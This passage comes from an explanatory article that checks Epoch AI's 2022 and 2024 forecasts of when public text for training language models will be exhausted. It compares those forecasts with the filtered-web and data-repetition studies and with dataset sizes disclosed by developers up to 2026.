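Some reports combined the 2022 and 2024 projections. Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026* correctly gave the 2024 study's range of 2026 to 2032, but also listed the 2022 ranges for low-quality text and images among that study's results. It said that high-quality text would be gone before 2032 "at the latest", which applies the end of the 2024 range to a category from the 2022 paper. The 2024 stock already includes ordinary web pages of sufficient quality, so it cannot be treated as the high-quality stock of 2022 with a separate supply of low-quality text lasting until 2050.

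In January 2026, The Asia Business Daily reported in *The Structural Limits of Artificial Intelligence Revealed by Data Depletion* that Epoch had "recently" warned that high-quality text could run out between 2026 and 2030. Neither version of the paper has that range as its main result. The article may have combined the earlier version's category of high-quality text with a shortened form of the later version's interval.

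In August 2026, a Chinese article, 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* ("AI is eating up the internet, and we are running out of things to feed it"), gave the two forecasts in consecutive sentences. It said that public text would run out between 2026 and 2032, then that high-quality text might run out as early as 2026, two years before public text as a whole. This implies 2028 for all public text, the year in which compute-optimal training would reach the limit of the stock under the revised forecast. The date for high-quality text seems to come from the 2022 paper, though the paper's wording was "before 2026", not "as early as 2026". When the article appeared, the latest date in the paper's intervals for high-quality text had already passed.

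## How the projections held up, 2023 to 2026

Of the three projections, only the one for high-quality text can be scored so far, because both of its intervals ended in 2025. In May and June 2023, two research groups that cited the 2022 paper published results that cast doubt on the stock estimate behind that projection. One group studied which text is good enough to train on, and the other studied how many times a model can train on the same text.

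### Filtered web text

The estimate of nine trillion words was based on the assumption that books, papers and code make up a fixed share of good training data. Penedo and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, tested whether a model needs such sources. They filtered and deduplicated pages from Common Crawl, which removed nearly 90% of the documents and left about 5 trillion tokens of English. They then trained small models on this text and compared them with models trained on other datasets. On a set of language tasks, the RefinedWeb models averaged 56.2% at the smaller of two sizes and 59.8% at the larger, compared with 53.4% and 57.9% for models trained on The Pile, which mixes web pages with curated sources.

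The margins are small, but even a tie would have undermined the estimate, because if web text alone works as well as a curated mixture, the amount of usable text doesn't depend on how many books exist.

RefinedWeb's five trillion tokens, or about 4 trillion words, fell within the 5.4 trillion words of good web text that the 2022 method implicitly allowed for. But Penedo and colleagues had found them in just one archive and one language, with strict filters. The approach also worked at scale. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), web text made up 84% of the 3.5 trillion tokens used for the Falcon models.

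### Repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, asked what developers should do when they run out of new text. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs (passes through the same data). In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters trained on the same total amount of text. One trained on 178 billion different tokens once, and the other trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's prediction error was only 0.5% higher.

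To put a value on repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the data term in the Chinchilla formula with "effective data", the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) are equivalent to 3.7U new tokens, but 16 epochs are equivalent to only about 10.5U. More repetition never raises the total above 16U.

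That ceiling applies to ordinary language models, which predict the next token. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the same formula to compare them with diffusion language models and found that the diffusion models do better when data are scarce. The 2022 forecast left out such gains in data efficiency.

A developer who has used all the good text can still increase the effective amount several times over by training on it repeatedly. This doesn't change the exhaustion date as the paper defined it, because dataset size is measured in unique words.

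### The revision of June 2024

Villalobos and colleagues accepted both findings in their 2024 revision. They stopped dividing text into high and low quality and estimated a single stock of usable public text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Their median estimate for when developers would have used all of it was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Epoch AI attributed the increase since 2022 to a factor of five from filtered web text and a further factor of two to five from repetition. The old estimate was 9 trillion words, or 12 trillion tokens. Multiplying it by these factors gives 120 to 300 trillion tokens, and the new central estimate is at the top of that range.

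Multiplying Epoch's component estimates also roughly reproduces the new figure. Epoch put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens. If 20% of that is usable, within Epoch's range of 10 to 40%, about 100 trillion tokens remain, and a threefold gain from repeating the data brings the total to 300 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues' results had suggested a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times, but Epoch lowered the upper figure to five because a larger gain would require an inefficient number of passes over the data. By the formula above, a fivefold gain takes between five and six passes.

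The 2022 estimate should be compared with the figure of 100 trillion unique tokens, or 75 to 80 trillion words. By Epoch's own later reckoning, its 2022 estimate of the supply of good text was too low by a factor of about eight.

"Will we run out of data?" also underestimated growth in demand. A new fit to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 gave growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year [0.27; 0.48], or 2.4 times. The paper's rate of 0.22, or 1.66 times, is below that interval. Correcting the stock moves the exhaustion date later, while correcting the growth rate moves it earlier. Starting from FLAN and using the larger stock, demand would catch up with the stock in late 2029 at the old growth rate and in early 2026 at the new one, less than two years after the original median.

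The revision gives no exhaustion date for images. It converts them into text equivalents, at about 30 tokens per image, only to assess whether they could make up for a shortage of text, and concludes that they could not. Its estimate of 300 trillion image tokens corresponds to about 10 trillion images, more than twice the 2022 median, which supports the suspicion that the earlier estimate was too low.

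### Datasets reached the projected size on time

The table lists some of the dataset sizes developers have disclosed since 2024, converted to words at 0.75 words per token. The 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock was 9 trillion words, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

| Model | Developer | Release or report | Trillion tokens | Trillion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | Databricks | March 2024 | 12 | 9 |
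| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 27 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | February 2026 | 17 | 13 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 33 | 25 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | July 2026 | 45, not all text | at most 34 |

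The paper accurately forecast how large training datasets would become. DBRX's dataset matched the central estimate in March 2024, between the paper's two median dates of 2024.1 and 2024.5, and Llama 3's passed it a few weeks later.

Some closed models may have crossed this threshold somewhat earlier. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra didn't report dataset sizes, but Villalobos and colleagues note that, given estimates of the models' computing budgets, they would have needed about 13 trillion tokens if trained compute-optimally.

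The compute projection was right partly because Meta trained Llama 3 on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which the projection didn't account for. For the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rule gives about 4.6 trillion tokens, or 3.5 trillion words, which is below even the lower limit of the stock estimate. Meta used more than three times as many tokens to make the model cheaper to run. The method is more accurate for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. It gives about 11 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI lists the model's training data as 16 trillion.

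### The supply did not stop their growth

Qwen3, released 13 months after DBRX, used three times as many tokens. Its 27 trillion words were well above the upper limit of the stock estimate. If good text had run out in 2024, datasets should have stopped growing at about DBRX's size, or grown only by taking in worse text.

Token totals are an imperfect test of the projections, because they can include text that the 2022 estimate left out, such as text written by other models, or count the same text more than once. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes data in up to 119 languages and dialects, some of which the 2022 estimate may not have covered, and says that the developers fine-tuned a vision-language model to extract more text from documents. Totals also depend on the tokeniser. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training total of 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would exceed 15 trillion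 with any of the other tokenisers its developers tried.

The clearest case is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Its developers trained on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-written text, used no synthetic data in pre-training, and tried to remove AI-written pages. The tokens amount to 23 trillion words, a third more than the upper limit of the 2022 estimate. Repetition could explain the excess. If the model saw each text twice on average, the unique text would total about 11 trillion words, within the estimate's range. Even then, a single company would have gathered more than the paper's central estimate for the whole world, and it would be hard to argue that Microsoft had found nearly all the good text.

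But growth in disclosed datasets has slowed since Qwen3. Inkling, released almost 15 months later, used only 25% more data, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, notes that this total includes images, audio and video as well as text. The other 2026 models in the table used less than Qwen3. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, but Epoch appears to have inferred this figure from the model's computing budget. The same table lists only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss model released on the same day.

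A shortage of good text is one possible explanation for the slowdown. The revised estimate is about 100 trillion usable unique tokens, so a developer using 30 or 40 trillion would already have taken the text that was easiest to get. But developers also have other ways to improve a model. *Kimi K2* (2025) credits its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, with getting more out of each token, and Moonshot trained this trillion-parameter model on less than half the data used for Qwen3. Epoch AI still describes the largest public datasets as about ten times larger than those in use, although that comparison is with unfiltered text. The leading American laboratories rarely publish their totals, so the slowdown may also partly reflect which developers disclose theirs. The evidence doesn't settle the cause, but the estimate of nine trillion words was too low in any case, because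 the slowdown began at 27 trillion.

### Low-quality text and images

The projections for low-quality text and images can't be judged yet, because the earliest interval begins in 2028 for text and 2032 for images. Even if all of Inkling's data were text, it would amount to less than 5% of the median estimate of 741 trillion words for the stock of low-quality text, and about half of the lower limit of 69 trillion.

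It is possible to see how much the low-quality date depends on the growth rate. If S is the stock, D the largest dataset and g the yearly growth factor of datasets, and the stock grows by 7% a year, the time until they meet is:

years = ln(S/D) / (ln g − ln 1.07)

If training datasets start at FLAN's 1.87 trillion words in September 2021 and grow by a factor of 1.66 a year, they reach the paper's median stock in about 2035. The paper's simulation gave 2032.4, so central values alone don't reproduce it exactly. At the revised growth factor of 2.4 a year, datasets reach the same stock in 2029, six years earlier.

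Neither rate fits the whole period since 2021. Starting from FLAN, growth of 1.66 times a year would have produced a dataset of about 22 trillion words by July 2026, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced about 130 trillion. The largest disclosed totals are 25 trillion words for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 27 trillion for Qwen3 and at most 34 trillion for Inkling. The slower rate from 2022 looked much too low in 2024 but has so far come closer. If datasets continued to grow only as fast as they did between Qwen3 and Inkling, about 20% a year, they would not match the stock until the 2050s. Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that the projected low-quality date means little without a reliable growth rate.

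### Scaling rules and machine-written text

One of the paper's stated conditions was that the scaling law behind its compute projection would hold. The square-root relation between compute and data may still be sound, but developers no longer train at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters are active for each token. Microsoft AI places the compute-optimal range for its models at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but deliberately trained its main model on about 860. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for 49 billion active parameters, or about 670 tokens per active parameter.

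For a given computing budget, the optimal amount of training data grows with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. Raising that number from 20 to between 100 and 200 makes the optimal dataset 2.2 to 3.2 times larger. While compute doubles every six months, as the paper assumed for the early years, this increase brings the exhaustion date forward by 14 to 20 months. Developers who train on far more data than the optimum would run out even sooner.

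Synthetic data adds to the supply of training text, and some developers now use it on a scale comparable to the 2022 paper's estimate of all high-quality text. Arcee's Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which collects such figures from model reports, lists more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated while preparing its data. Synthetic text isn't yet a necessity at 30 trillion tokens, since Microsoft pre-trained a model at that scale without it. The 2024 revision described the evidence for synthetic data as mixed. The evidence was strongest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but repeated training on a model's own output could make later output more uniform.

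Machine-written text also complicates the paper's model of supply, which counts only what people produce. According to a report cited by Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models alone were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, they would produce nine trillion words, the size of the whole high-quality stock in 2022, in three months. Most of this output stays in private conversations, but some ends up on web pages. A count of the web in the 2030s will therefore include text that the 2022 model did not cover, and anyone checking the low-quality projection will have to decide whether to exclude it.
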